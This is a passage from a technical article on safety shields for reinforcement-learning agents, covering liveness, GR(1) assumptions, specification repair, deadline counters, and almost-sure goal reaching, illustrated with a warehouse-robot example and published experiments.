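The new shield blocks the entrance to the storeroom and otherwise allows what the old one allowed. It still lets the robot wait at A forever, because A is in the region. Georgescu and colleagues state this limit for their shields, which work the same way. If the environment behaves as assumed, the liveness goals remain achievable from every state the agent visits, but the shield does not enforce them. Guaranteeing progress would also require fairness in the robot's own choices.

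The shield's own corrections can also block the robot's progress. In an earlier example, a forklift was on the crossing at every odd-numbered step, and the shield sent the robot back to A each time it tried to cross. The crossing is clear at every even-numbered step, so the assumption holds, and both A and B are in the winning region. Delivery therefore remains possible at every step, but the shield's corrections prevent the robot from ever completing it.

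The two designs prevent different failures:

| Failure | Matching the unshielded agent | Keeping the goal winnable |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits at A for ever | allows it | allows it |
| Shield always withdraws the same grant from the arbiter | prevents it | allows it |
| Robot chooses the storeroom | allows it | prevents it |
| Shield replaces the ramp with the storeroom | allows it | prevents it |
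| Shield sends the robot back to A each time | allows it | allows it |

A better replacement action would fix the last failure but not the first, because the shield never intervenes while the robot waits at A.

### Writing down what the environment must do

Georgescu and colleagues write their specifications in a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification says that if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees:

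(θᵉ ∧ Gρᵉ ∧ ⋀ᵢ GF Jᵢᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ Gρˢ ∧ ⋀ⱼ GF Jⱼˢ).

The superscript e marks the environment and s marks the system, which here means the agent with its shield. For each, θ describes the start, ρ is a rule for every step, and each J is something that must happen infinitely often. In the warehouse, ρᵉ describes how the robot's actions change its position, and Jᵉ is "clear". For the system, ρˢ forbids crashes and Jˢ is "delivered".

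Engineers accept this restricted form because it takes much less computation to solve. The time needed for full temporal logic can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Solving GR(1) takes time at most quadratic in the size of the state and transition space, according to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019).

Synthesis tools read the formula more strictly than a plain implication. The system must keep its step rules for as long as the environment has kept its own, so the robot must avoid crashes even if the crossing never clears again, and is excused only from the delivery goal. The stricter reading is needed because a plain implication would excuse the system from everything if one assumption were ever broken. The robot could then crash today because a forklift will park on the crossing tomorrow and never leave.

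A badly chosen assumption can make the specification realizable but the system useless. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives the example of a system that must answer requests with grants but must withhold the grant while a cancel signal is on. If the environment cancels all the time, the system can't meet this specification. Assuming that the environment never cancels makes the specification realizable, but the resulting system ignores the cancel signal. Similarly, a robot built on the assumption that the crossing is always clear would not need to check for forklifts. The paper instead computes assumptions that are sufficient for the goals and that the environment can satisfy.

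### Winning by breaking the assumption

An implication is also true when its left side is false, so a system can meet its specification by making the environment break an assumption. Suppose forklifts normally park in the storeroom, and a robot inside it leaves a forklift stranded on the crossing. Once the robot is in T, the crossing never clears again, so GF clear is false and the implication holds. T therefore belongs to the winning region, and the shield lets the robot enter even though the robot will never deliver another parcel.

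*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* reports that synthesis tools regularly produce systems that win this way. Its method rules them out by supposing that the environment will meet its assumptions unless the system prevents it, so stranding the forklift no longer excuses the robot from reaching its goal.

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, use an existing test to look for the same loophole before they build a controller. The test replaces the system's goals with an impossible one and checks whether the system can still win. If it can, it must be winning by breaking an assumption. In the altered warehouse, the test would reveal the storeroom trick.

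Conner and colleagues synthesize controllers that choose a robot's high-level actions, such as planning a path or carrying it out. Any of these actions can fail and need another attempt, so the specification has to cover retries. With one way of assuming that retries are fair, the synthesis tool produced controllers that met their specification but could enter cycles from which the robot could no longer reach its goal. Conner and colleagues compared several formulations on six sets of tasks, including a coffee maker and a quadcopter, and only one formulation gave usable controllers in all six. Their software now searches every controller for deadlocks and such cycles, and does not deploy the controller if it finds either.

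*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) argues that a system should do four things: behave correctly when its assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they fail, keep trying for goals it can't guarantee, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions where possible. Traditional synthesis from temporal logic provides only the first. If a forklift breaks down on the crossing, for instance, a robot that keeps trying would wait at B in case someone moves the forklift, but the GR(1) specification would also be satisfied if the robot stayed at A.

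### Repairing the specification during operation

If the environment breaks an assumption, the shield's guarantee no longer applies. Georgescu and colleagues built a shield that responds by changing its own specification. A checker compares every step with the assumptions. When a step breaks one, the system pauses the agent and does the following:

1. A learning program weakens the broken assumption until it permits what has just happened.
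2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still guarantee its goals. If so, it computes the new winning region and the agent resumes.
3. If not, the tool produces an environment strategy that defeats the goals. The learning program weakens the goals until that strategy no longer defeats them, and this repeats until the specification is realizable.
4. The tool computes the winning region for the weakened goals, and the new shield takes over.

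They tested this on a simulated mine pump with two rules. The pump must be on in the step after high water, and off in the step after methane, because pumping in methane risks an explosion. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. In the test the two sometimes coincided, and then no action could satisfy both rules. The repair dropped the assumption and limited the high-water rule to times without methane.

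The table shows the results in deployment. Rewards are negative because the reward function penalizes pumping, switching the pump and high water. An episode counts as a success if it satisfies the methane rule and the weakened high-water rule throughout.

| Controller | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0.00 |
| Learning agent, static shield | −747 | 0.00 |
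| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 1.00 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1018 | 1.00 |

The static shield enforced both original rules where it could, and let the agent's own action through where the rules conflicted. This happened in only about 1% of steps, but it caused violations in every episode. The adaptive shield removed these violations with little or no loss of reward. Its average reward was 18 lower, with standard errors of 10 and 7 on the two averages. The fixed controller was just as safe but much more expensive, because it always pumps by the same rule, while a learning agent can pump early when electricity is cheap. This is a good argument for a shield that leaves the agent some freedom, but it has little to do with progress, since both pump rules are safety properties.

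Georgescu and colleagues do describe a version with a liveness goal, which is that high water always clears eventually. The environment could prevent this by keeping methane in the mine for ever. They therefore add the assumption

GF (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane),

which says that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often, so that the pump gets a chance to run. Because this assumption is a liveness property, no history can violate it. The checker can at most warn an engineer after a long wait, and no repair begins.

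### Divers out of reach

The second experiment uses the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies. The safety rule is never to run out of oxygen, and the liveness goals are to keep rescuing divers at each of four depths. In training, the submarine had 64 units of oxygen and used one per step underwater. In the test, it used two per step once the supply fell to 48.

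| Shield | Score in the test | Episodes without running out of oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Static, considers oxygen only | 0.2 | 1% |
| Static, considers oxygen and depth | 0 | 0% |
| Built for the faster rate from the start | 76 | 100% |
| Adaptive | 59 | 100% |

The adaptive shield did about as well as the one that anticipated the change, given standard errors of 20 and 14 on their scores. Both agents scored far lower than in training, where they reached 225 and 262.

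It helped that oxygen consumption doubled when the supply reached 48 units, because the submarine was still close enough to the surface to return at the higher rate. At the deepest level, it has little more than 40 units left, and surfacing at double consumption would take 46. If consumption had doubled there, no repair could have satisfied the oxygen rule.

The success rate in this experiment measures only compliance with the oxygen rule. Georgescu and colleagues leave out the rescues because they are "a liveness-type constraint that cannot be enforced". However, after the repair dropped the broken assumption, the goals were no longer realizable, because the faster consumption put some divers out of reach. The repair then deleted the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest levels, and its log, which ends with "Success", lists both deletions.

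### What does a repaired goal still protect?

After a repair, the shield keeps the remaining goals achievable but no longer protects the deleted ones. In the warehouse, this could turn a temporary problem into a permanent one. Suppose the specification assumes that a forklift never blocks the crossing for more than three rounds, and one stays for a fourth. If the repair deletes the delivery goal, the objective is once again only to avoid crashes. The winning region grows back to {A, B, G, T}, and the shield lets the robot enter the storeroom. The forklift may leave one round later, but by then the robot may already be in the storeroom and unable to leave.

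In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) define a repair as a realizable specification whose assumptions permit what happened and in which neither the assumptions nor the goals are stricter than before. They point out that a specification that assumes nothing and demands nothing meets this definition. They therefore prefer repairs that keep the goals as strong as possible and, when the goals are equally strong, those that weaken the assumptions least.

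This ordering often ranks neither of two different goals above the other. In the mine, a repair that deletes the methane rule gives a controller that always pumps, and one that deletes the high-water rule gives a controller that never pumps. Neither remaining rule is logically stronger than the other. An engineer would keep the methane rule because an explosion is worse than a flood, but the formulas contain nothing about explosions or floods.

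Weakening a rule is usually better than deleting it. Limiting the high-water rule to times without methane changes the controller's duties only in the situation that the original specification left out. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel tested a program that searches for such changes on five specifications, and in every case it found a repair that ranks above plain deletion in their ordering. Because the search can be long, with more than 4,500 candidate specifications examined for the mine pump, they recommend preparing repairs in advance.

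Even a repair that ranks highly can contain the loophole described above. The program's final repair for the mine pump keeps the high-water rule in full. It assumes that methane and high water never occur together while the pump is running, and it lets the pump run after methane if both are present at the next step. Now suppose that both appear for the first time while the pump is off:

- If the controller leaves the pump off, the high-water rule requires it to be on at the next step. If the methane or the high water has gone by then, the methane rule requires it to be off, so the controller loses.
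- If the controller switches the pump on at once, methane and high water are present while the pump is running. This breaks the assumption about the environment, and the controller has no further obligations.

The controller can therefore guarantee success only by running the pump in methane. The specification is realizable and ranks above both deletions, but the engineer who wrote the methane rule would reject it. The test that Conner and colleagues use checks for this kind of flaw, so it would make sense to run it after every repair.

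The blocked crossing has a gentler repair. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel let the learning program replace "always" with "infinitely often" in an assumption. In their example, a controller shares out access to a data bus on the assumption that nobody ever locks it. When somebody does, the program can weaken the assumption to "the bus is unlocked infinitely often" without giving up any goal. In the warehouse, the assumption "at most three rounds" would become "the crossing is clear infinitely often", which would keep both the delivery goal and the block on the storeroom.

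But this repair replaces a testable assumption with one the checker can't test. If the forklift has broken down and nobody ever moves it, the robot can wait at B forever. No step will show that the new assumption is false, so the checker will never trigger another repair.

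## Can a deadline replace "eventually"?

An engineer who wants to guarantee deliveries can require one within k steps instead of "eventually". This is a bounded-liveness requirement:

delivered ∨ X delivered ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ delivered,

where Xᵏ means "k steps from now". Any violation shows after k steps, so this is a safety property and an ordinary shield can enforce it. Any filter that guarantees a delivery puts some limit on the wait for it anyway, so the engineer may as well choose the limit.

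### Adding a counter to the state

The shield needs to know how much time is left, so the engineer adds a counter to the game:

1. Replace each state s by the pairs (s, n), where n is the number of steps left, from k down to 0.
2. Set n to k whenever the robot starts at A with a new parcel, and lower it by one at every step.
3. Treat every pair (s, 0) as unsafe unless s is the delivery point G.
4. Solve the safety game and apply the usual shield rule.

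The counter has k + 1 possible values, so the new game has up to k + 1 times as many states as the old one.

The removal algorithm now rules out the storeroom T without a separate rule. It removes (T, 1) because the only action there leads to the unsafe pair (T, 0), then removes (T, 2) because the only action there leads to (T, 1), and so on up to (T, k). If a forklift may stay on the crossing forever, the algorithm removes every pair at A and B in the same way, so the robot can't guarantee any deadline, however long.

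Now suppose that forklifts never block the crossing for more than three steps in a row. The game also has to record how long the current blockage has lasted. The algorithm then keeps exactly the states in which enough steps remain:

| Robot at | Steps the crossing has just been blocked | Steps needed to guarantee delivery |
|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| A | any number | 5 |

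From A, the worst case is one step forward, three steps waiting and one step crossing. The shortest deadline the robot can guarantee is therefore k = 5. The shield allows an action if enough steps remain after it, which gives the following rules:

| Steps left | Allowed at A | Allowed at B when the way is clear |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | wait, go forward | wait, go back, cross |
| 5 | go forward | wait, cross |
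| 4 or fewer | (never occurs) | cross |

With k = 5, the robot has to go forward at once and cross as soon as the way is clear, so the agent has nothing left to decide, as under the takeover shield. With k = 8, the robot may first spend three steps at A on something else, such as waiting for a second parcel. Passing up a clear crossing can delay the robot by more than one step, because another forklift may arrive and stay for three. A robot at B with four steps left must therefore cross at the first opportunity.

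The deadline also removes the conflict between delivery and minimal interference. If the robot tries to wait at A with five steps left, the shield has to intervene then, because waiting could make a violation unavoidable. For each fixed k there is again a most permissive shield, while there is none for "eventually".

A larger k gives the agent more freedom but weakens the guarantee. Counting the step back from G, the robot delivers at least once every 6 steps for k = 5, every 9 for k = 8 and every 101 for k = 100. An agent that prefers waiting may use all the time it gets. While learning, the agent also needs to observe the counter, like any other internal state of a shield. The shield leaves the robot free until the spare steps run out, whereas some other designs increase the pressure gradually.

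### How much does the counter cost?

Hardware engineers have tried replacing "eventually" with a limit on the reaction time in common temporal-logic patterns. The table shows the overhead of shields that can recover from repeated errors by the circuit.

| Requirement | Limit in steps | States in the specification | Time to compute the shield | Logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p happens | 256 | 259 | 39 s | 106 |
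| if q ever happens, p happens then or later | 4 | 7 | 0.02 s | 54 |
| the same | 16 | 19 | 0.05 s | 89 |
| the same | 64 | 67 | 0.58 s | 114 |
| the same | 256 | 259 | 38 s | 150 |
| after q, p happens before r does | 12 | 14 | 168 s | 49,840 |

In the first two patterns, each extra step adds only one state to the specification, but the computation time grows faster. Raising the limit from 64 to 256 steps made it about 65 times longer. The last pattern takes far more computation even with a limit of 12, because after an error the shield has to track many states the circuit might be in. A simpler shield, which stops minimizing its corrections if a second error occurs during recovery, took 5.4 seconds to compute and needed 2,901 gates.

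Deadlines have also worked in a simulated drone mission. A human operator sends the drone from one waypoint to the next, and a pre-shield lists the permitted waypoints. The rules include three kinds of deadline:

- The drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps.
- If a ground sensor reports a target, the drone must visit an assigned location within seven steps.
- If the battery is low, the drone must reach a landing site within ten steps.

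The map alone has 16 states. Adding the seven-step deadline for one sensor raised the number of states to 84, and adding the ten-step battery deadline instead raised it to 115. Both are below their upper limits of 16 × 8 = 128 and 16 × 11 = 176. Each shield took less than two seconds to compute.

At one point in the simulation, the drone had already spent two steps in the restricted zone. The shield then blocked every waypoint inside the zone, including the current one, so the drone had to leave, but the operator could still choose between two waypoints outside.

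### Deadlines on a clock

Many machines have deadlines in seconds instead of steps. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) constructs shields for such systems from timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Its example is a light switch that, while off, must blink at least once every three time units. A post-shield passes the switch's signals on unchanged until any further delay would be unsafe. It can't detect whether the switch is about to act, so at that moment it may send the signal itself. A pre-shield lists waiting as a permitted action until time runs out.

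Clocks slightly complicate the definition of safety. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains that a requirement to respond within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property because time keeps advancing. If a model allowed infinitely many actions within three seconds, an agent could keep acting without ever reaching a three-second deadline.

A deadline can also apply to the shield. *Shield Synthesis*, by Bloem and colleagues, describes hardware shields that are "k-stabilizing", meaning they may deviate from the circuit's output for at most k steps after an error. The timed version in *It's Time to Play Safe* returns control to the system within a fixed time, provided the system makes only one temporary error, of a kind the engineer has modelled. For some systems, this guarantee is impossible. For instance, if an error changes a clock that the system never resets,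 the shield and the system may never agree again.

The same paper tests timed shields without the recovery guarantee on a line of simulated cars. A learning agent controls the cars behind the leader and gets a higher reward for keeping them close together. A training episode ends early if two neighbouring cars come within 5 metres or drift more than 200 metres apart, so the agent can't succeed by parking the cars. With the shield, every training episode ran to its full length. After training without a shield, an agent controlling the ten-car version crashed in 983 of 1,000 simulations. Adding the shield afterwards prevented every crash and raised the average reward from 170 to 608. Agents that used the shield both during and after training averaged 342. This conflicts with the advice to train an agent with the filter it will use later, but the paper calls for more experiments before drawing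 a conclusion.

### Steering a robot to arrive on time

For a robot that moves continuously, an engineer can calculate the spare time directly. In Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, a robot has to visit moving targets before set deadlines while it learns another task. For a single target, the spare time is

b = τ − (D + vτ)/(u − d),

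where τ is the time left, D the distance to the target, v the target's top speed, u the robot's top speed and d the strongest disturbance, such as wind. The fraction is the travel time if the target moves away at full speed and the disturbance always works against the robot.

Suppose a charging station is 60 metres away and can move at 1 metre per second. The robot can move at 4 metres per second, but wind may slow it to 3. With 90 seconds left, the station could be as far as 150 metres away by the deadline. The robot would need 50 seconds to travel that distance against the wind, so it has 40 seconds to spare. A control barrier function filter then keeps this spare time, b, from falling below zero.

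If there are several targets, the method searches for an order in which the robot can reach them all on time even in the worst case. It then reserves enough time for the later trips. If several orders work, it picks one with fewer repeat visits, which leaves more time for learning.

In the first test, the robot had to visit one of two moving charging stations in every window of 90 steps. It met this requirement 99.56% of the time during training. The second test had a charger and two randomly moving targets, and the robot had to stay at each target for ten steps. The success rate was 95.2%. In both tests, the robot earned less than one without deadlines because it had to keep leaving the area where it collected rewards.

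Most of the failures were late arrivals. When the robot's speed limit makes the filter's condition impossible to meet, the filter relaxes the condition by an amount ε. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot is then at most ε/γ late, where γ is a constant of the filter. But the filter computes ε while the robot is moving, so engineers can't know the maximum delay in advance unless they can bound ε. The method is also limited to robots that can move in any direction. A vehicle that needs time to turn would require a different calculation.

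### When deadlines conflict

A robot may be able to meet each of several deadlines separately but not all of them together. In the drone mission, two sensors could report targets at opposite ends of the map while the battery was running low. Each added deadline also multiplies the number of possible counter combinations, so two seven-step deadlines and a ten-step deadline have up to 8 × 8 × 11 = 704 combinations for each place on the map. The published computation times cover only one of these longer deadlines at a time.

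Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning*, study such conflicts among sensors that share a wireless link. The latest reading from each sensor must never be older than a limit D. If a reading has age A and the link refreshes a fraction r of it, its age at the next step is 1 + (1 − r)A. The sensor therefore meets its deadline if

r ≥ (A + 1 − D)/A.

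For example, if a reading has age 8 and a limit of 8, r must be at least 1/8. If only half of the link's capacity gets through, the sensor needs a quarter of the link. Four such sensors use the whole link, so a fifth would make the deadlines impossible to meet.

A learning algorithm proposes how to divide the link, and the shield changes the proposal to the nearest division that meets every deadline. In ten test runs with four sensors, the shield missed no deadlines, while four other schedulers missed them in 1.65% to 64% of steps. These results are for ages in the model, and individual packets could still arrive late unless the link meets stronger assumptions.

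However, the shield checks only the next step. If the success rate in the example fell to 40%, the four sensors would need 125% of the link's capacity, and no way of dividing it among them would work. The shield would then fall back on making the largest overrun as small as possible. Solving the full safety game would show whether the shield should have refreshed the readings earlier, but this requires a limit on how bad the link can get.

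Another solution is to guarantee only the most important deadlines. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) does this for a processor that runs several tasks. A state is unsafe if a hard deadline has been missed, while missing a soft deadline only adds a penalty. The state includes the time left for each task, so the usual shield rule can protect the hard deadlines, provided the processor can meet them all.

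In their example, a hard task and a soft task each start a new job every three ticks of the processor's clock, and each job has a deadline of two ticks. The hard job takes one tick. The soft job takes one tick with probability 0.4 and two with probability 0.6. The processor can always finish the hard job on time, but it can also finish the soft job on time only if that job takes one tick. If the penalty for missing a soft deadline is 10, the best safe schedule has an average penalty of 2 per tick. A schedule that never runs the soft task is just as safe, but its average penalty is 3.33 per tick. The shield permits both schedules, so a learning algorithm has to find the better one.

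Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also tried replacing the guarantee with large penalties for missed hard deadlines. The agent still missed some deadlines, even after long training.

### Is the deadline arbitrary?

Choosing k = 8 over k = 9 is arbitrary if nothing about the task depends on the choice, and an agent with a good reason to wait longer can't.

In practice, though, the task often has a deadline. A battery lasts for a limited time, a customer expects the parcel by the evening, and a reading that arrives too late can't prevent an accident. In these cases "eventually" is a less accurate requirement than a deadline, because a delivery a hundred years from now would satisfy it.

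The safety game gives the shortest deadline the robot can guarantee, but that number depends on the worst case in the model. If a forklift blocks the crossing for 50 steps once a year, no deadline below 52 is realizable, even if the robot almost always delivers within five steps. A deadline of 10,000 steps is easy to meet under the original three-step assumption, but it lets the robot idle at A for 9,995 of those steps.

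The engineer can keep long blockages from making the robot miss its deadline by counting only the steps when the crossing is clear. Suppose the robot must deliver by the second clear step after it starts at A. It can use the first clear step to reach B and the second to cross. If a forklift stays forever, the count stops and the robot can wait without breaking the rule, so the shield needs no assumption about how long forklifts stay. If the crossing is clear infinitely often, every run the shield allows contains a delivery. The delivery may still come too late for the customer, but the robot can't delay it by repeatedly waiting when the crossing is clear.

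## Does random choice guarantee that the agent finishes?

An engineer with no basis for choosing a deadline can settle for a weaker guarantee. Suppose the robot at B tosses a coin whenever the crossing is clear, and crosses on heads. The probability that it is still at B after n clear steps is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the robot delivers with probability one if the crossing keeps clearing. The same reasoning applies to robots that choose at random everywhere and don't know exactly where they are, provided the shield keeps the goal reachable. But delivery can take an extremely long time, and the reasoning fails if the random choices become too rare over time.

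### Sure and almost sure

*Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) defines two kinds of success. A policy wins surely if every run it can produce meets the objective. It wins almost surely if the runs that meet the objective have probability one. The coin-tossing robot delivers almost surely but not surely, because every toss in a run could come up tails.

In a Markov decision process, if crashes have probability zero, no crash can occur at all. This is because a crash happens after finitely many steps, and every finite history that can occur has a positive probability. A failure to deliver, however, takes an infinite run, which can have probability zero even if each of its finite histories has a positive probability. So it may still be possible for the agent never to deliver, even when the probability of that is zero.

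This is also why an almost-sure guarantee needs no common deadline. The argument from König's lemma requires every allowed run to contain a delivery. The filter allows the coin-tossing robot to wait forever, but the coin tosses make the probability of that run zero, so the guarantee depends on how the agent chooses as well as on the filter. Each level of confidence below 100% still has its own deadline. The probability that the robot has crossed is over 99% after 7 clear steps and over 99.9% after 10, but it doesn't reach 100% after any finite number of steps.

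### When the robot doesn't know where it is

Junges and colleagues proved a general result for partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. Their objective requires the agent to reach a goal and avoid all forbidden states with probability one.

The agent's belief support is the set of states it might be in, given its past actions and observations. If the current support is b, and the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

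b′ = { s′ | s′ fits the observation z, and a can lead from some s in b to s′ }.

To compute it, the agent needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The winning region for this objective is a set of belief supports from which some policy can meet it. Junges and colleagues define two properties that a set W of belief supports may have:

- W is deadlock-free if every support in W has an action after which the next support is certain to be in W.
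- W is productive if, from every support in W, a finite path made up of such actions leads to the goal.

If the robot can see where it is, each support is a single place. The set {A, B, G, T} is then deadlock-free, but it isn't productive because no path leads out of the storeroom T. The set {A, B, G} is productive. A deadlock-free set of safe supports is enough for safety, whatever the agent does inside it.

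With partial observation, there may be a path between supports that the agent can't actually follow. Suppose the robot can't tell A from T, and its wheels sometimes slip. If it tries to go forward and nothing changes, it may have slipped at A or be in the storeroom, T. The support {A, T} has a path to B, but a robot in T can never take it. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a model built only from belief supports reaches its target with probability one but the real system does not. The algorithm by Junges and colleagues avoids this error by requiring a path from every state the agent might be in.

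A robot in a productive winning region can still wait at A forever. Junges and colleagues therefore require the agent to be fair, which means that if a belief support comes up infinitely often, the agent must take every allowed action there infinitely often. Waiting forever at A is unfair because the robot never goes forward. They show that any fair agent whose shield keeps it in a productive winning region reaches the goal with probability one.

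The proof idea is easiest to see for an agent whose probabilities don't change over time:

1. From every situation in the region, a path of at most n steps leads to the goal, and the shield allows every action on it.
2. Let η be the smallest probability of any single step on these paths, counting both the agent's choice and the environment's response. The agent then reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least ηⁿ.
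3. If it doesn't, it is still in the region and step 2 applies again. After m rounds, the probability that it hasn't arrived is at most (1 − ηⁿ)ᵐ, which falls to zero as m grows.

The environment's probabilities replace the assumption GF clear. If the crossing is clear with the same positive probability at every step, it is clear infinitely often with probability one.

The shield needs a more accurate model to guarantee that the agent finishes than to guarantee safety. Carr and colleagues prove that the shield guarantees finishing if the model contains exactly the transitions that can really occur, whereas a safety shield still works if the model contains extra ones. If the model includes a back door to the storeroom that someone has since bricked up, the shield will treat the storeroom as productive and let the robot in.

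The winning region can also be too small to use, because a belief support gives a state with probability 0.0001 the same weight as one with probability 0.49. Random choice doesn't help when the shield blocks every action. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested a belief-support shield on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway and estimates its position with an error-prone neural network, and the winning region was empty. In a maze with 50 states and only three different observations, the same kind of shield blocked every action at some point in 98% to 99% of runs. Scarbro and Mangal's own shield tracks probabilities and accepts some risk. At its safest setting in the maze, it still blocked every action in 80% of runs, and another 6% ended in failure.

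### How long can "probability one" take?

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that the guarantee sets no upper limit on the number of steps. A simple corridor shows how much this can matter.

The corridor is ten steps long, with a wall at the start (cell 0) and the goal at cell 10. At the wall, the robot can only move forward. In every other cell, it moves forward with probability p and back with probability 1 − p. Let tᵢ be the average number of steps it needs to get from cell i to cell i + 1, so t₀ = 1. From any later cell, it takes one step. If that step goes back, the robot first has to return to cell i and then try again:

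tᵢ = 1 + (1 − p)(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ), which gives tᵢ = (1 + (1 − p)tᵢ₋₁)/p.

For p = 0.5, this is tᵢ = 2 + tᵢ₋₁. The ten values are 1, 3, 5, up to 19, and they add up to 100. For p = 0.1, the equation is tᵢ = 10 + 9tᵢ₋₁, so each cell takes about nine times as long as the one before. The first four values are 1, 19, 181 and 1,639, and the tenth is about 872 million. The ten values add up to about 980 million steps, or 31 years at one step per second.

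| Probability of moving forward | Average steps, corridor of 10 | Average steps, corridor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 980 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The robot arrives with probability one in every row of the table. With p = 0.5, it has about a 99% chance of arriving within 400 steps. With p = 0.1, its chance of arriving within a million steps is about 0.1%.

A learning agent can easily end up with p = 0.1. Suppose it has wrongly learned to prefer going back, but picks a direction at random in one step out of five. It then goes forward in one step out of ten. This agent is fair in the sense of the theorem, but it would take too long to finish to be useful in practice.

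Partial observation can make even the shortest path very long. Belly and colleagues construct a system with n + 2 states in which the agent can't find out exactly where it is in fewer than 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With 22 states, that takes more than a million steps. The benchmark tasks are much easier, but Junges and colleagues report that shielded agents moving at random took many steps to reach their targets.

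### When exploration fades

Carr and colleagues write that a policy is fair if it takes every allowed action with positive probability. This is true if the probabilities depend only on the current belief support. There are finitely many supports and actions, so there is a smallest probability, which the proof can use to obtain η. But a learning agent's probabilities change over time, so there may be no smallest one.

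Suppose the robot crosses on its k-th opportunity with probability 1/2ᵏ. It has a positive chance every time, but the probability that it never crosses is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.29.

Nearly all of the agent's chance of crossing comes at the beginning. If it misses the first ten opportunities, the probability that it will ever cross is about 0.1%.

If the robot's chance of crossing at its k-th opportunity is pₖ, always below 1, then it eventually crosses with probability one exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite.

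| Chance on the k-th opportunity | Probability of never crossing | Average number of opportunities needed |
|---|---|---|
| always 1/100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1/(k + 1) | 0 | infinite |
| 1/2ᵏ | 0.29 | infinite |

In the middle row, the robot eventually crosses with probability one, but its average wait is infinite. The probability that it is still waiting after n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), which falls too slowly for the average to be finite.

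Many learning algorithms explore by choosing a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Engineers usually lower ε during training, which does no harm if the agent has learned to deliver. If it has learned to wait, like the robot that received a penalty of 3 for every blocked crossing, only exploration can get it across. Once ε reaches zero, the agent will never deliver, even though the shield still keeps delivery possible.

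Lowering ε slowly may not be enough if the robot needs several exploratory steps in a row. Suppose it prefers to stay at A. On attempt k, starting from k = 2, it goes forward with probability 1/k and then crosses with probability 1/k, and otherwise ends up back at A. Either choice alone would happen infinitely often if the robot had the opportunity on every attempt. Both happen together with probability 1/k², and the probability that the robot never crosses is

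(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

On a longer route, ε must fade even more slowly. An engineer can restore the guarantee by keeping ε above a fixed minimum, but the robot may still take as long as the one in the corridor if the learned policy leads it away from the goal.

### Planning under the shield

A robot can also plan its way to the goal while it operates. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines productive winning regions with a planner that simulates many possible futures before each step and takes the action with the highest estimated return. The paper describes two ways to apply the shield. Prior pruning removes blocked actions only from the robot's next move, while on-the-fly backtracking also removes them from the simulated futures.

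One way to handle a large map is to divide it into smaller parts, such as the rooms of a building, and compute a winning region for each. This worked for a model with 1.2 million states, where computing a single region for the whole model exceeded the one-hour limit. The combined region can be smaller than the full one, because it omits places from which the robot has to go back through another room before it can advance.

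The table shows average results over ten runs with these combined regions. The agent earned 1,000 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. Obstacle and Refuel resemble the learning tasks of the same names. In Rocks, the robot must not collect dangerous rocks.

| Task | Unsafe visits, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, prior pruning | Return, on-the-fly backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
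| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

The shielded robots never visited an unsafe state in these tests. But with prior pruning, the average return was negative in three of the four tasks. A robot that reaches the goal can have a negative return only if it has accumulated more than 1,000 in penalties on the way, so most of these runs probably never reached the goal. Sheng and colleagues explain that prior pruning can favour actions that lead to larger penalties in the long run, because the planner's estimates include futures that the shield would block.

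Sheng and colleagues write that an agent which stays in a productive winning region is guaranteed to reach the goal, but this leaves out the fairness condition. Their planner always takes the action it rates highest, so it may keep passing over the one that leads toward the goal. On-the-fly backtracking improves the estimates and made the robots much more successful, but it doesn't make the planner fair. Occasionally choosing at random among the allowed actions would make it fair, as long as the probability of doing so stayed above a fixed minimum.

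*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a later planner for robots among moving obstacles, which computes new winning regions as the robot moves. A belief support belongs to one of these regions if it is safe and has an action that leads only to other winning supports, up to a fixed number of steps ahead. These conditions don't require a path to the goal, so the storeroom would satisfy them.

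## Can a shield push the agent towards its goal while it runs?

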